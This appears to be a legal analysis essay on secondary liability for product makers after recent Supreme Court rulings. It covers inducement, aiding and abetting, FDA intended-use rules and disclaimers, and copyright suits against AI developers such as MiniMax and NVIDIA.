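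Amarin's strongest argument relied on the combination of Hikma's statements. Brittain reported for Reuters that Amarin told the justices it had not sued seven other companies that make generic Vascepa, which suggested that Hikma's wording was unusual. Cooley thinks that a plaintiff can still rely on the totality of a defendant's statements. But statements with separate innocent explanations do not become suspicious merely because there are several of them. There must still be an explanation for why an innocent company would have made them all, and Hikma could give one.

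The ruling is more troubling for plaintiffs who suspect worse conduct but can't get the proof. StreamCast's draft advertisements, for instance, came from inside the company. A company with careful press releases and candid internal emails could get an inducement suit dismissed before anyone outside had read the emails. The Congressional Research Service raises a different concern, that brand-name companies may have less reason to pay for research into new uses of old drugs.

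Lawyers expect the ruling to matter well beyond medicine. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement* (2026) says the ruling builds on *Cox* and expects courts to apply it to copyright inducement as well. Bloomberg Government's *High Court's 'Skinny Label' Ruling Boosts Patent Case Defenses* (2026) says it gives technology companies a new defence. Reed Smith's *Non-Patent Implications of Supreme Court's Skinny Label Hikma Decision* argues that plaintiffs who accuse drug companies of promoting unapproved uses should have to meet the same standard, because the FDA's test of intended use has similar wording.

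### Willful blindness

A company might try to avoid liability by making sure it never learns of an infringement. The Supreme Court addressed that tactic in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer with a cool outer shell. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong, where SEB's fryers carried no American patent number, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check its design against existing patents and did not tell him what it had copied. He missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha supplied its fryers to an American company for sale in the United States.

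The Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the acts infringe a patent, but that willful blindness satisfies this requirement. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate action to avoid learning of it. Justice Alito's opinion treated willful blindness as more culpable than recklessness, and Pentalpha met the test because it had arranged for its lawyer not to find out.

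A model developer would probably be willfully blind if its security staff strongly suspected that a group of accounts belonged to fraudsters and a manager deleted the logs so that nobody could confirm it. But willful blindness would establish only knowledge. A patent owner would still have to prove active steps, and in copyright, knowledge is not enough under *Cox*, however a company acquires it.

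### Mexico's case against the gun makers

Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, yet its government says that as many as 90% of the guns found at its crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers, mostly for negligence, arguing that they had not taken reasonable care to keep their guns away from traffickers.

A 2005 American statute, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun companies over other people's crimes. One exception covers a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns and so caused the harm. Mexico therefore alleged that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun dealers, which is a federal crime. Its suit now depended on the manufacturers' intent rather than their carelessness.

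Mexico's complaint alleged that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to impose controls on their dealers, such as bans on bulk sales or sales from people's homes, and designed and marketed guns to appeal to the cartels. They had increased production of military-style rifles, and one company made a .50 calibre sniper rifle that cartels had used against the police and the army. Colt sold .38 calibre pistols called "El Jefe" (the boss), "El Grito" (the cry) and "Emiliano Zapata 1911", which had a picture of the Mexican revolutionary and the motto that it is better to die on one's feet than to live on one's knees. Mexico added that criminals could file off the serial numbers, which made guns harder to trace.

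### The test from Twitter v. Taamneh

To judge these allegations, the justices relied heavily on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Victims of an ISIS attack in Turkey had sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms. The Court unanimously dismissed the claim. Mayer Brown (2023) summarises its test as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another’s wrongdoing". Under this test, a plaintiff who can prove less knowledge needs to prove more assistance, and vice versa.

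The companies had given ISIS no special treatment. Their recommendation software matched ISIS videos with people likely to watch them, but it treated cooking videos the same way. The Court regarded the software as part of the general service. Justice Thomas worried that a looser test would make "ordinary merchants" liable for any misuse of their goods.

*Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, a post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, says Congress had asked for a broader standard. The statute pointed courts to *Halberstam*, a 1983 case in which a woman was held liable for a killing by the burglar she lived with. She had kept the accounts for his stolen goods but did not know about the killing. Thomas adopted the case's framework but not its exact wording, and the post's tone makes plain its view that he disregarded Congress's instructions.

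In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same principles to guns. Justice Kagan wrote that an accomplice must act affirmatively to further the crime and must intend the crime to succeed. The accomplice must usually help with a specific wrongful act. A company can be an accomplice to a whole category of crime, but only if its participation is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts as aiding it unless the company had an independent duty to act. Ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal also rarely counts.

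For contrast, Kagan described *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case about a mail-order pharmacy that sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, or about 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders, used high-pressure sales methods, and continued after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. The Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction because it had joined "both mind and hand" with the doctor.

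Mexico alleged nothing comparable. The manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers. Mexico did not name the rogue dealers in its complaint or explain how a manufacturer two levels up would know who they were. Mexico itself said the manufacturers treated honest and dishonest dealers alike. Kagan doubted that selling to a known lawbreaker on ordinary terms, "without more", could ever count as aiding and abetting.

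Justice Kagan addressed the allegations about design and marketing in one paragraph and said they added "nothing of consequence". Military-style rifles were legal in most places, and many ordinary people bought them. The pistols might be "coveted by the cartels", as Mexico alleged, but they might also appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans". No federal law required serial numbers that criminals could not remove, and failing to improve a design does not make a company an accomplice. The reasoning resembles the staple-article rule, because a design or slogan that appeals to many lawful buyers proves little about the seller's purpose, even when criminals like it best.

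Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately that Mexico's main failure was that it did not identify particular violations of law. According to *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025), she thought Mexico was blaming a whole industry for practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". A year later, she took a similar view of the generic drug industry's customs in *Hikma*.

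### Three sentences a model developer might publish

No statute protects model developers from lawsuits the way one protects gun makers, so the retired teacher can sue for negligence, which Mexico could not do. The two rulings matter to her if she also claims that the developer encouraged the fraud or was an accomplice to it. State courts decide most fraud claims and may apply their own version of aiding and abetting, but they would find the Supreme Court's reasoning hard to ignore. Three sentences that the developer might have published would lead to different results.

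Her complaint already quotes the advertisement promising messages in any voice the customer likes, which is a general claim of ability. Under *Hikma*, that claim has an obvious innocent explanation, since people want help with a firm letter to a landlord or a cheerful wedding speech. Under *Smith & Wesson*, it is like the Zapata pistol, which appeals to some criminals and to a great many other people. The system prompt's instruction not to ask users for their reasons also has an innocent explanation, because most customers would find the questions tiresome. The Federal Circuit's old approach might have let her combine the two and proceed, but the Supreme Court's approach probably would not.

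Suppose instead that the advertisement had said, "Write to them as their bank, and they'll pay without checking." That sentence is affirmative and clear, and it names an unlawful use. It has no obvious alternative explanation, because no honest customer needs to deceive people about who is asking for their money. It would also be strong evidence that the developer wanted the fraud to succeed, which Mexico could not show of the gun manufacturers. Unlike Mexico, the teacher can also name the man, the messages and the day she lost her money. The usage policy's ban on impersonation would help the developer little because the advertisement contradicts it, whereas Hikma's small print worked because nothing else on the website contradicted it.

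Hints fall between these two examples. "Sounds exactly like the real thing" is harmless on a page for novelists, but a developer that posted it on a forum where criminals trade stolen card numbers would find it hard to give an innocent reason for doing so. Inducement can be implicit if it is clear to the relevant audience, so where a company advertises can matter as much as the wording.

Suppose the model card says only, "This model is intended for business correspondence", although the company's testers had reported the week before that the model would write a convincing fake bank message for anyone who asked. Under these rulings, omitting this known misuse proves almost nothing about intent, because the sentence that does appear is lawful and ordinary, and silence is not an active step. Knowing that terrorists used its platform did not make Twitter an accomplice to terrorism, and knowing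 that some customers commit fraud would not make the developer an accomplice to this man.

The teacher could reply that Twitter only carried what ISIS wrote, whereas the developer's model composed the messages that deceived her. That difference makes the help more substantial, so under *Taamneh* it should reduce how much she has to prove about the company's state of mind. But she would still have to show some culpable participation, and a chatbot that writes for everyone on the same terms looks more like a general service than like the morphine pharmacy.

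Her case would be stronger if the security team had reported the fraudster's account and a salesperson had then offered him a discount to send more messages. Those facts would be close to *Direct Sales*, whatever the model card said. The company's silence could also matter if a law required it to disclose or prevent the misuse, because Kagan's rule on omissions makes an exception for an independent duty to act. Without such a duty, the testers' report is much more useful to her in the negligence claim, where she has to prove only that a reasonably careful company would have acted on it.

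## Disclaimers under the FDA's rule and the drug paraphernalia law

Hikma and the gun makers won because their opponents had to prove that the companies had encouraged or joined in someone else's unlawful act. The FDA instead studies a seller's words to decide whether a product is a drug or a medical device. Under federal law it is one if the seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the seller then usually needs the agency's permission. Peppermint oil sold as a flavouring, for example, can be an unapproved drug if another seller intends it to treat an illness. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to deny any medical purpose, and the FDA has a long-standing rule for deciding whether to believe them.

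### The FDA's rule on intended use

The rule has almost identical versions for drugs (21 CFR 201.128) and devices (21 CFR 801.4). It defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labeling, so the FDA infers the purpose from outward evidence and doesn't have to accept the seller's own account. The device version, *Meaning of intended uses* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), allows evidence that includes labels, advertisements, oral and written statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution. A seller's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose it has never advertised can also count.

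The reference to knowledge worried manufacturers, who can hardly avoid learning that doctors prescribe their drugs for unapproved uses. Read literally, the rule could have meant that this knowledge created a new intended use, for which the manufacturer had neither approval nor an adequate label. In August 2021, the FDA added a limit after a process of nearly six years, described in *A Question of Intent* (2021) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The agency will not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. But it refused to limit itself to promotional claims, which manufacturers had wanted, according to *FDA finalizes long awaited intended use rule*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

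The 2021 limit protects only products that the FDA has already authorised or has exempted from the usual notification before sale, and it concerns only use by health care providers. It does not protect a company whose product has no such status and whose customers use it to diagnose themselves. Because of the word "solely", the FDA can still combine a company's knowledge of a use with other evidence.

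### "For research use only"

On 24 August 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Royal Peptides, a Florida company that sold semaglutide (the active ingredient of the weight-loss drug Wegovy), tirzepatide and other injectable compounds on its website. The company marketed its products "for research use only" and "not for human or animal consumption", wording that a genuine laboratory supplier might also use.

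The FDA set out its evidence in *Royal Peptides LLC* (2026). One web page listed a "once-weekly injection for convenience" among the benefits of tirzepatide and reported that study participants had lost up to 22.5% of their body weight. Laboratory researchers have little use for a convenient weekly schedule. The company also sold bacteriostatic water, which people use to dissolve powdered drugs for injection, and offered a "peptide guide" and a "peptide calculator". The FDA wrote that these "collectively provide the means to prepare an injectable drug for human administration".

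Some of the other quotations were much weaker evidence. The FDA cited a page saying semaglutide "may be examined in research involving metabolic signaling", which would prove very little on its own. The argument depends on the weight-loss claims and the injection supplies, because they contradict the disclaimer.

A warning letter is an accusation, not a court's finding, and Royal Peptides had fifteen business days to answer. But the FDA has taken the same position repeatedly. In a March 2026 letter, *Gram Peptides*, it reasoned that selling bacteriostatic water beside injectable peptides made the water a drug too. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *FDA Turns Up the Heat on GLP 1 Dupes*, counts five companies in one batch of letters that were sent to sellers of weight-loss injectables labeled "for research use only".

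The calculator example shows that the tools supplied with a product can outweigh its label. If a comparable rule applied to AI developers, a company that banned fraud in its usage policy but offered customers a library of bank letterheads would be in a similar position.

### Drug paraphernalia and likely use

Shops that sell marijuana pipes have also long relied on disclaimers. According to the Justice Department, pipes and bongs frequently carry a "misleading disclaimer" that they are for use only with tobacco. The federal drug paraphernalia statute, 21 U.S.C. 863, makes it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to sell equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs.

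As the U.S. Code's *Drug paraphernalia* sets out, a court may consider eight factors, along with anything else that is logically relevant:

- the instructions provided with the item;
- descriptive materials that explain or show its use;
- national and local advertising about its use;
- the way the seller displays it;
- whether the seller is a legitimate supplier of similar goods, such as a licensed tobacco dealer;
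- the item's share of the business's total sales;
- the existence and extent of legitimate uses in the community;
- expert testimony about its use.

The Supreme Court interpreted an earlier version of the drug paraphernalia law, with the same definition, in *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994). Lana Acty ran a shop in Iowa, and police seized bongs, scales, chemicals for diluting drugs, and advertisements for "Coke Kits" and "Free Base Kits". Acty argued that "primarily intended" referred to the seller's state of mind, so the government had to prove she wanted her customers to use the goods with drugs.

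Justice Blackmun's majority opinion rejected that reading. Some goods are "designed for use" with drugs because their features leave only contrived alternatives, such as using a bong as a flower vase. For other goods, "primarily intended" refers to how customers generally are likely to use the item. Blackmun noted that the Drug Enforcement Administration's model law had listed an owner's statements about an item's use among the relevant factors, and that Congress had left them out of its own list. Under this test, a sign reading "tobacco only" affects a pipe's status only if it changes what customers are likely to do with the pipe.

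The seller must still have a guilty state of mind, but Blackmun held that knowledge is enough. The government has to prove the seller knew that customers in general were likely to use the goods with drugs, but not that the seller knew what any particular customer would do. Blackmun wrote that requiring purpose would be "inappropriate" because a seller's purpose is to sell, and the seller is indifferent to what happens afterwards. If the law required purpose, people could sell cocaine kits and escape conviction by showing that indifference.

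The lower courts applied the objective test strictly. A West Virginia shopkeeper named Myers wanted to tell a jury that other shops and his distributors had assured him his pipes and bongs were legal. The trial judge excluded the evidence as irrelevant, and the appeals court agreed in a ruling available on Justia.

In *Cox*, by contrast, indifference to what customers did was a defence. In 1994 all nine justices had accepted knowledge of likely use as sufficient, including Justice Thomas, who wrote *Cox* 32 years later. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Congress had made selling paraphernalia a crime in its own right. A bong also has almost no lawful use, so it resembles the "tailored" service that is still evidence of intent under *Cox*.

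General-purpose models are more like the scales in Acty's shop. Blackmun acknowledged that applying the law to scales, razor blades and mirrors might raise "more serious concerns", but he left the problem aside because Acty's business was devoted largely to obvious paraphernalia. He did explain that ordinary objects such as scales may be paraphernalia in a particular shop because of how the owner displays and sells them. Justice Scalia, joined by Kennedy and Thomas, would have found it enough that the seller intended customers to use an item with drugs. The majority replied that one customer's remark about paper clips making good roach clips (holders for the end of a marijuana cigarette) could not turn a box of them into paraphernalia.

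If Congress passed a law on fraud tools in the same form, it would not cover the chatbot in the retired teacher's case, because fraud is not its likely use. It might well cover a product builder who sold the same model as a "bank alert kit". Similarly, under the FDA's rule, a distributor or seller who intends a product for uses other than those its manufacturer intended must supply adequate labeling for those uses.

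### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

In January 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space in its chatbot where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes the product as designed to support medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." In July the company opened the service to adults across the United States.

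In the same announcement, OpenAI promised help with understanding recent test results and preparing for appointments. It wrote that more than 260 physicians had worked with it over two years and commented on the model's answers over 600,000 times, and that their work shaped "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". OpenAI also estimated that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*, in the Australian magazine Information Age, notes that the marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve symptoms.

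In *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the disclaimer cannot keep the product out of the FDA's reach. They write that OpenAI knows people will use the product to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor, and that if it lacks safeguards against this, the gap is an intentional design feature. They also point out that one function intended for diagnosis is enough to bring a product under the agency's authority, even if its other functions only encourage healthy living.

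Their argument about missing safeguards is the weakest part. It comes close to treating any failure to prevent a use as an intention to promote it, whereas in the peptide cases the FDA relied on things the sellers had supplied. OpenAI's description of its product is better evidence of intent, because a product that reads a person's blood tests and advises how soon to see a doctor does some of the work of a triage nurse.

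OpenAI can reasonably answer that medical websites have explained test results for years, and that helping someone prepare for an appointment assumes a doctor will make the diagnosis. Unlike Royal Peptides, the company has a disclaimer that fits most of its marketing. Martin and Peile reply that a medical website gives every reader the same page, while ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's records, which makes people more likely to rely on them. The 2021 amendment doesn't help OpenAI much, because the FDA has not authorised the product and its users are consumers, not health care providers.

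### The wellness exception and the FDA's restraint

OpenAI could also argue that its product is for wellness. In 2016 Congress excluded software from the definition of a device if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA's guidance *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, explains how the agency interprets that exception and treats low-risk wellness products. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) quotes examples of acceptable claims, including helping people manage stress, eat healthily and improve the flow of "qi".

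Law firms disagree about how much the guidance changed. Foley's *Digital Health Policy* describes it and a companion document on clinical software as relaxing the restrictions on wearables and other low-risk products, while Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says they are not wholesale revisions. On either view, the seller's claims and the software's functions still matter. Exercise advice easily fits the exception, but an explanation of an abnormal blood test is hard to call unrelated to disease. A separate exemption for software that supports clinical decisions covers only certain tools for health care professionals, so it does not cover consumer chatbots.

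The FDA has not said which side of the line ChatGPT Health falls on. In August it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content). The agency proposed to assess a product's risk by how far it directs or takes action and by how serious the result of a wrong answer would be. But the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the agency did not address when such software is a device in the first place. On the page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy. Patients, hospitals and companies sent in hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

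The paper is clearer about who would be responsible. When a company builds a medical device on someone else's general-purpose model, the FDA expects the device maker to evaluate the finished product. A developer that only supplies the model could volunteer information about it for the device maker to cite with permission. This division of roles would not apply to ChatGPT Health, since OpenAI both develops the model and sells the finished product.

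By September the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reported, and commercial chatbots remained outside the agency's oversight in practice. The law firm Akin wrote in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (2026) that it had seen no FDA enforcement against a medical chatbot by May. The closest case is a 2025 warning letter to SeniorLife, whose app used AI to assess mobility and memory. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the company had registered the app as exercise-measuring equipment but promoted it for predicting falls and detecting early Alzheimer's disease. The FDA treated it as an unauthorised device. Because the letter concerned what SeniorLife promoted, it is a poor guide to how the FDA would treat a company that makes no such specific claims and prints a disclaimer.

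States and injured users have moved faster than the FDA. On 1 May Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI, a service whose users create and talk to fictional characters. An investigator had found a character that claimed to be a doctor licensed in the state and gave an invalid licence number. The board alleges the unlawful practice of medicine, a state-law claim that doesn't require the chatbot to be a medical device. Lawyers told Law360 that courts have hardly begun to decide whether chatbots are medical devices or wellness products.

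In July Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, according to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (*OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架*, 2026). Winters alleges that ChatGPT, using the older GPT-4o model, told him his dizziness and blood pressure swings were not warning signs. He says he delayed treatment for about six weeks and then nearly died of blood clots in his lungs. He also wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health until an independent auditor has found it safe. OpenAI denies the claims, and its spokesman said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

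The disclaimer therefore does not settle the product's legal status. The FDA would count it as evidence and weigh it against the lab-result feature, the advice on urgency and the advertisements. Neither the agency nor a court has done so yet. Winters's claims for negligence and strict liability (liability for a defective product without proof of fault) do not depend on what OpenAI intended. A jury could decide that a general warning was not enough if the chatbot had told a sick man he was fine.

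## Copyright suits over what AI users generate

Copyright owners who sue AI developers mostly allege that the developers copied their work to train models. Before *Cox*, many also claimed contributory infringement, arguing that developers knowingly helped users who infringed by asking a model for a newspaper article or a film character and getting something close to the original. Several plaintiffs dropped this claim after March 2026. The claim survived in two cases, in one because of the company's advertisements and in the other because of a few pieces of code.

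### Claims that rested on knowledge

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on their pictures. According to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists refile with a clearer account of who had infringed which work. Their new complaint alleged that Stability had induced infringement by distributing the model to others. Orrick let that claim proceed in August 2024, partly because Stability's chief executive had said that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. If that was true, people who ran the model would be making copies, and Orrick found it plausible that Stability had designed it to make infringement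 easy.

The boast about compression was better evidence of what Stability's model contained than of what the company wanted. It was not an invitation to copy a particular picture, and an executive could be proud of the compression without caring what users did with the model. A defendant today would cite *Hikma* and argue that such pride is an obvious alternative explanation for the boast.

The claims that judges allowed in 2025 did not depend on any boast by the developer. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, let the New York Times's contributory claim proceed in April. His *Opinion & Order* (2025) did the same in December for Ziff Davis, which owns the news site Mashable. In California, Judge Eumi Lee dismissed a similar claim by music publishers against Anthropic in March, a day after refusing them an injunction, according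 to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). She revived it in October because the publishers now plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to produce song lyrics, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025).

A third developer, Cohere, also failed to win dismissal of part of a suit brought by Advance Local Media and other publishers. The publishers objected to "substitutive summaries", their term for summaries that could stand in for the article. *Reflections on Judge McMahon’s denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Cohere's defence that its model only put facts into new sentences. The judge rejected that defence.

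The lower courts' old test, which required knowledge and material contribution, suited these plaintiffs. Material contribution was easy to show against a company whose model had generated the infringing text. Knowledge was not much harder to show, since a copyright owner could inform the company by letter.

### What plaintiffs dropped in 2026

After *Cox* made knowledge insufficient for contributory liability, OpenAI quickly asked Judge Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on little more than the complaints and the answers to them. The newspapers and Ziff Davis abandoned their contributory claims, and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news publisher, filed a new complaint without a contributory claim. The music publishers dropped their contributory claims against Anthropic, and Advance Local and its fellow publishers dropped theirs against Cohere.

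The New York Times and the Daily News tried to preserve part of their case by asking to add new theories of contributory liability against Microsoft, OpenAI's long-standing partner. Judge Stein refused in an August order and gave both papers fifteen days to file complaints that conformed to it (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

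Few of these plaintiffs switched to inducement, which would have required them to show that OpenAI or Anthropic encouraged people to obtain articles or lyrics without paying. Both companies advertise help with coding and office work, so their marketing contains little evidence of such encouragement. Vague statements of intended use are weak evidence of a developer's good faith, but they help the developer a great deal here because a plaintiff cannot use them to show encouragement.

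The newspapers lost less than this suggests, because they still accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of direct infringement, and a usage policy is hardly relevant to that claim. AI developers are also more exposed to direct infringement claims than Cox was, since a chatbot composes its answers on the company's own computers. Developers reply that the person who types the request makes the copy. If judges agree, the contributory claim will matter much more, because vicarious infringement would be the only other way to hold the company responsible for its users' copies.

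### The Hollywood studio in your pocket

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, runs Hailuo AI, which makes pictures and short videos from written requests. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California in September 2025. Their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces Hailuo's versions of Yoda, Bart Simpson, Batman and many other characters, which the studios obtained with one-line requests.

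The complaint opens with MiniMax's slogan, "Hollywood studio in your pocket". On its own the slogan proves little, because it would also appeal to a film student with an original script.

MiniMax's other advertising is much harder to explain away. Its YouTube channel carried a video called "Superheroes will heal your soul", with Deadpool, Wonder Woman, Superman and others. Its Instagram page used the Joker, Shrek and the Minions, and one Minions video received more than 18,600 likes. Another Instagram post, marked as a "paid partnership" with Hailuo, included instructions to open the app and "just type what you want", then showed "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park" in the request box. After "a short time and boom!", the video appeared, and the post ended with a call to download the app.

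The studios also relied on Hailuo's Explore page, where visitors can watch videos made for other customers and read the request behind each one. They argued that showing the requests encouraged customers to ask for similar videos. Hailuo also puts its logos on the videos unless the customer pays to remove them, so its name appeared beside the studios' characters.

Nanonoble, a Singapore company that the studios say acts for MiniMax, asked the court to dismiss the case. It relied on *Cox* and argued that American copyright law does not reach training done abroad (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims*, 2026). Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused on 22 May 2026. He thought the defendants' many arguments focused on details and missed the larger picture (Bloomberg Law, *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances*, 2026),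 and that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement" (MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios*, 2026).

Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* explains that the judge relied on MiniMax's targeted advertising for the contributory claim. MiniMax had used the studios' own characters to promote Hailuo's ability to reproduce them, and the judge treated this as an affirmative step to induce infringement. The lawyers Drew Kastner, Edward Baxter and colleagues also stress, in *AI Back in Court* (2026), that MiniMax sponsored tutorials showing users how to make videos of those characters.

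This is the AI case closest to *Grokster* so far. StreamCast had only drafted some of its most incriminating advertisements, while the complaint alleges that MiniMax paid for a demonstration that gave customers the exact words to type. Hailuo plainly has lawful uses, and the studios did not have to prove otherwise.

Much of the rest of the complaint could not have supported the claim by itself. Customers who posted their own Hailuo videos of Elsa or Superman were not speaking for MiniMax. The studios also noted that Hailuo blocks some violence and nudity, and that rival services screen requests and results for copyrighted material. Under footnote 12 of *Grokster*, a missing filter can support other evidence of intent but is not enough alone. The advertising allegations will face a harder test later, when MiniMax can dispute who wrote the paid posts and whether it approved them.

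### NVIDIA's scripts

The other claim that survived is about copying that customers might do before they have a model. Three authors, Abdi Nazemian, Brian Keene and Stewart O'Nan, sued the chip maker NVIDIA, which also offers the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that companies use to build and train their own language models. The plaintiffs alleged that the toolkit came with scripts (small automated programs) that would download a collection of training text called The Pile and prepare it for use. The Pile included a set of about 196,640 books, including theirs, which they say came from a pirate site.

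NVIDIA responded with the argument that had just succeeded in *Cox*. In a brief filed nine days after the decision, NVIDIA (2026) described the toolkit as a general-purpose platform that customers also use for speech recognition, the analysis of biological molecules and training on licensed or public-domain text. It said it had never promoted the toolkit as a way to get copyrighted books. It added that the download option was off by default, that customers had to modify the script to use it, and that the script worked with any dataset. It also said the authors suing it had not named any customer who used the toolkit to download The Pile. NVIDIA warned that if an optional setting could make it liable, any feature of a cloud platform or a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) could also create liability.

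Judge Jon Tigar rejected this on 5 May. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that he agreed with the authors that the question was the purpose of the scripts, not of the whole toolkit. The authors alleged that the scripts existed only to speed up infringement, so the scripts could count as tailored to it. He also accepted the inducement claim, because NVIDIA had allegedly encouraged infringement by writing and distributing code to fetch the books. NVIDIA had argued that inducement requires advertising or promotion, but Tigar said advertising is just one example of an inducing act.

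The judge dismissed the authors' separate claim of vicarious infringement but allowed them to try again. He did so because they had not shown that NVIDIA could stop customers from obtaining the books elsewhere, or that The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) calls the ruling carefully limited, since Tigar had to assume that the authors' account of the scripts was true. That account can be challenged, because the Pile contains much besides the disputed books, and NVIDIA says it trained its own model on other parts of it. If the script can fetch those parts without the books, or fetch a customer's own files, it has other uses even when a court considers only the script.

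His reasoning on inducement may prove more controversial. If writing a tool counts as encouragement, plaintiffs could bring an inducement case over almost any product, and the staple-article rule would protect very little. A stronger argument for the ruling is that this tool allegedly pointed to one named collection. A script that downloads The Pile is close to a written instruction to download it, and most people would regard an instruction as encouragement.

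### Model, feature or script

Tigar's choice of whether to examine the whole product or one part largely decided whether the tailored-service claim could survive, and the same choice will come up whenever a general-purpose product has a suspicious part. A chatbot or a model-building toolkit has too many lawful uses to count as tailored to infringement, but a single script within it may have only one use. A judge who examines the script alone can therefore infer intent from it, without the advertisements, emails or other evidence of encouragement that a plaintiff would need if the judge considered the whole product.

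The tailoring test comes from patent law. In *Lucent v. Gateway* (2009), Microsoft defended a tool for picking calendar dates by pointing to the many lawful uses of Outlook, the email program that contained it. The Federal Circuit judged the tool separately, because otherwise a company could protect any infringing component by including it in a useful product. Tigar's approach fits that reasoning well.

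Judges still need to limit how finely a plaintiff can divide a product, because any product can be divided until one piece has only a bad use. For example, an image model's ability to draw Yoda has no other use, so if it counted as a separate service, that service would be tailored to infringement. Every image model would contain thousands of such services, and *Sony* would no longer protect anyone. A workable limit would be to examine separately only what the developer built or supplied as a separate thing, such as a script, a preset button, or a small add-on file that teaches an image model to draw a single character. This would exclude anything the model can do merely because of its training.

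Even that limit leaves hard cases. Grok's "spicy" mode had its own label and switch, although the same underlying model handled ordinary requests too. A template can be a single sentence that the developer places before the user's request. Suppose the developer in the retired teacher's case had supplied a script that downloaded stolen lists of bank customers and prepared them for a mailing. Few judges would excuse the script because the chatbot also has lawful uses. They would hesitate more over a preset called "formal notice from an institution", which either a fraudster or a school could use.

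Which unit a court examines matters much less for inducement. Grokster's software had lawful uses, but the company lost because of what it had said and done. Blumenfeld could likewise rule against MiniMax without deciding whether to examine Hailuo, its underlying model or its Explore page.

### Midjourney's motion

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American image-generating company, in June 2025. Warner Bros. later brought a similar suit, which the court has joined to theirs. Both complaints predate *Cox*. According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, an account of the case by the law firm Sterne Kessler, the studios allege that Midjourney draws their characters even for customers who do not name them, and shows such pictures publicly to attract new customers and sell upgrades to existing ones.

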